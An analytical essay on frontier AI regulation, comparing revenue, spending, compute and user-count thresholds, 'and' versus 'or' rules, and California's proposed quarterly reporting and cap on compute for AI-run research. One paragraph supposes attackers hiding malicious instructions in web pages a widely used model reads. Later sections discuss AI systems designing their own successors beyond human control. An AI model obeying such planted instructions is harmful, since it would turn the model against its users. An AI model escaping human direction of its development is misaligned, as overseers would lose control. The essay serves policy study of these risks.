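A laboratory that has raised $2 billion from investors, spends $600 million a year on research and has no revenue would escape the heavier duties in California's SB 53, which depend on revenue. Revenue shows whether a company has found customers, which has little to do with whether its experiments are dangerous. The laboratory would also be below Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample threshold until it planned to spend more than $1 billion in a year. Yet if Heim and Koessler's 2024 price has halved as they expected, $600 million would buy 10^26 operations about 17 times over. The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* deals with this case better, because its criteria of scale include more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI and more than $500 million a year in AI research spending.

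A foreign company that publishes open weights is harder to regulate. It may meet a spending test, but American officials can't easily inspect its accounts, and the same budget buys different amounts of labour and computing in different countries. Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute if the developer publishes the number of parameters and training tokens, as DeepSeek did for V3, but nobody can work out a research budget from a set of weights. Some proposals leave such companies out. The California initiative would apply only to companies that do substantial AI research and development in the state, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). Even a law that covered the foreign company might achieve little if the company had no American assets, and people could go on using copies of the model they had already downloaded.

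The third case is a small company that distils a stronger model. It may have few staff and almost no revenue, and need very little compute, so tests of the developer and of training compute would both miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no "very good answer" to the spread of dangerous abilities beyond the leading companies. They suggest a separate company-level regime if only a manageable number of firms have a particular ability, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if many do. Regulators could also require the stronger model's developer to watch for customers who collect the model's answers in bulk, but that wouldn't help if the model had open weights.

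Deliberate evasion seems easier to deal with. A company might divide $1.2 billion of research among three subsidiaries that spend $400 million each. Banking regulators already look at who controls a group of companies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think similar rules would work here because so few companies can plausibly claim to be at the frontier.

### The California Report's four kinds of threshold

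About three weeks before that paper appeared, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had reached almost the opposite conclusion. It distinguished four kinds of threshold:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees |
| Cost | Compute used in training |
| Model | Performance on benchmarks |
| Impact | Number of commercial users |

Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) says the working group warned that developer thresholds "may inadvertently ignore key players" and thought training compute might be the most attractive option. But the group advised against relying on compute alone. National Law Review describes its approach as combining factors, including capabilities and downstream impact.

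LawAI, a legal research institute, commented on an earlier draft and agreed that compute combined with other measures was better than a developer threshold. It also argued that any number will eventually become obsolete, so lawmakers should write definitions they can change quickly and easily.

The disagreement with Ball and Ramakrishnan is smaller than it looks. Headcount is a poor guide to danger, since a small team with enough chips can train a powerful model. Spending on AI research is also a characteristic of the developer, but it is much closer to the cost of what the company builds. The two sides disagree more about compute, and the models released over the following 18 months supported Ball and Ramakrishnan's view. They had already cited o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, as a strong model that a threshold of 10^26 operations would probably miss.

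An impact threshold can cover a danger that other thresholds miss. Suppose hundreds of millions of people and many government agencies use the same model. An attacker who hides malicious instructions in web pages that the model reads could disrupt a large part of the economy, even if the model has no dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan use this risk to argue for supervising the company, but a threshold based on the number of users would cover it more directly than one based on research spending.

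### Joining revenue to compute

Lawmakers who combine two tests have to decide whether a developer must meet both or only one. Four hypothetical developers illustrate the difference, with thresholds of $500 million in yearly revenue and 10^26 operations of training compute.

| Developer | Revenue | Training compute | Could its model do serious harm? | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
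| Alder | $5 billion | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Covers it | Covers it |
| Birch | $2 billion | 6 × 10^25 | Yes | False negative | Covers it |
| Cedar | $20 million | 2 × 10^26 | No | Leaves it out | False positive |
| Damson | $5 million | 10^24 | Yes | False negative | False negative |

Birch has an efficient model that is very good at hacking. Cedar has trained a large but harmless translation model, and Damson has distilled a dangerous model from somebody else's. The "and" rule produces no false positives and two false negatives, while the "or" rule produces one false positive and one false negative.

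The result depends on Cedar. If Cedar were instead a well-funded laboratory with a dangerous model and no customers, the "and" rule would have three false negatives, while the "or" rule would have one and no false positives. Neither rule covers Damson, because combining two tests can't identify a developer that meets neither, though a capability test could.

An "and" rule never covers more developers than either of its tests would alone. It therefore suits demanding duties, and it suits legislators who worry most about burdening harmless companies. An "or" rule suits light duties, but only if legislators word the revenue test carefully. If all revenue counted, a supermarket chain that had trained a small model to forecast milk sales would qualify. Legislators could count only revenue from AI products, though this might still cover a bank that sells an AI-assisted service. A test based on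 spending on general-purpose AI research would avoid most of these false positives.

SB 53 applies its lighter duties based on compute alone and its heavier ones based on both compute and revenue. Alder would have all the duties, Cedar only the lighter ones, and Birch and Damson none. New York's law requires both conditions for any duties, so it would cover only Alder. California's two levels make the mistake about Cedar less serious but don't cover the two dangerous models below the compute threshold.

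Ball and Ramakrishnan describe another combination that could help with companies that have several models. Once a developer had trained one model with more than 10^26 operations, company-wide duties would apply to the rest of its work. If Vladimir Nesov is right that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceeded that amount, the rule would also cover the company's smaller Claude models. It would cover Birch only if Birch had another, larger model.

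### Counting a company's AI-run research

Training compute is least informative when AI systems improve the methods for making their successors. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, a model above the threshold helps discover a much more efficient design, which the company then uses to train a stronger model below the threshold. They ask whether the law should cover the new model because of its origin, and what should happen if human researchers contributed a good deal to the discovery.

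California's November 2026 recommendations would avoid tracing a model's ancestry. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their compute, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research, according to Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. The recommendations need the Legislature's approval and are not legally binding, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* points out.

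This measures a company's activity over a period rather than the size of its models, so the reports would include automated experiments that SB 53's threshold mostly leaves out.

The share of compute that a developer devotes to AI-run research can be misleading, though. Suppose a company with many customers uses 10^28 operations a quarter and devotes 10% of them to AI-run research. A small laboratory without customers uses 5 × 10^26 a quarter and devotes 60%. The large company does more than three times as much AI-run research as the laboratory (10^27 operations against 3 × 10^26), but a cap of 20% would restrict only the laboratory. If the large company doubled its total compute, it could also double its AI-run research without changing its share. A cap on the number of operations used for AI-run research would avoid both problems, but officials would have to keep revising it, as they do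 any fixed number of operations.

Anthropic's own safety policy sets a different threshold, which is reached when AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as a year before. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, a range too wide to settle whether Anthropic had reached its threshold. A company can measure its compute more precisely than its progress, but the amount of compute doesn't show how much the research achieved.

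### What would count as AI research

Wiblin says the law must define AI research so that companies can't escape the cap by relabelling their work. This will be difficult because AI systems already help with nearly every stage of development. A model that corrects ten lines of training code for an engineer has contributed to AI research, but few people would call that research AI-run. Most would use the term if an agent designed an experiment, started it and chose the next one. Much of the work probably falls between these cases, with a person approving plans that a model has written.

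Legislators would also have to say which operations count when AI runs the research. Suppose an agent with 100 billion active parameters processes a million tokens while designing an experiment, and the experiment then runs on 100 chips for a day. The agent's work takes about 2 × 10^17 operations. The experiment takes up to 8.6 × 10^21, roughly 40,000 times as many. If the law counted only the agent's operations, a company could automate almost all its research and still report that AI accounted for a tiny share of operations. Counting the whole experiment might make that share jump when a company let an agent start work that people had designed.

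A cap on all AI-run research would also burden safety research and other useful work. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes identifying the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for those. A company that passed one would have incentives to move compute to developing new applications, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. These thresholds would burden useful work less, but regulators would have to separate safety work from capabilities work, even though research into how a model reaches its answers can help with both.

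### Objections to a cap

Dean Ball makes the best argument against a low cap in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, although he is opposing bans on using AI to improve AI, not California's plan in particular. He distinguishes weak recursion, in which people use a technology to make better versions of it, from strong recursion, in which the technology plans and builds its own successor. Metalworkers have long used iron to make more iron, and programmers use software to write software. Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion.

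He supports laws to keep people in control of AI development and wants the largest companies to accept outside evaluators, audits and incident reporting. But he thinks a ban on using AI as a research tool would sacrifice medical and economic benefits. It could also harm safety, because companies already rely on AI to monitor their agents and strengthen their computer security.

His distinction shows a mismatch between California's proposed cap and what the state wants to prevent. The Governor of California describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input", which is strong recursion, and Ball wants to prevent that too. But the cap, as Wiblin describes it, would apply to compute for AI systems doing AI research, and people may still direct much of that work. A company could therefore reach the cap while closely supervising its agents, or stay below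 it while letting them decide everything.

Supporters can reply that a company may drift from one kind of recursion to the other without an obvious moment to intervene. Rodriguez points out that each faster generation leaves less time to check a model before it starts helping to build the next. Ball himself expects that weak recursion could make the coming year's progress the fastest so far, with greater risks. This is a good reason to collect the quarterly figures soon, but a weaker reason to choose a cap now, since nobody has published figures showing what share AI-run research takes now or at what share people start to lose control.

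Companies might also challenge the law in court, and Wiblin expects them to claim that it violates free speech or regulates activity outside California. Timing is another difficulty, because a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Legislators could make it effective on signature with a two-thirds vote in both houses, or pass it by a simple majority in a special session and wait about three months after the session ends.

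The cap may not get that far. CalMatters reports that Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and one of the leaders of the 2025 California study, welcomed the new report's work on issues such as independent evaluation. Governor-elect Becerra has endorsed several of the other proposals, but Wiblin notes that Becerra did not mention the cap. The Legislature could still require the quarterly reports without the cap, which would give officials the figures they need to set one later.
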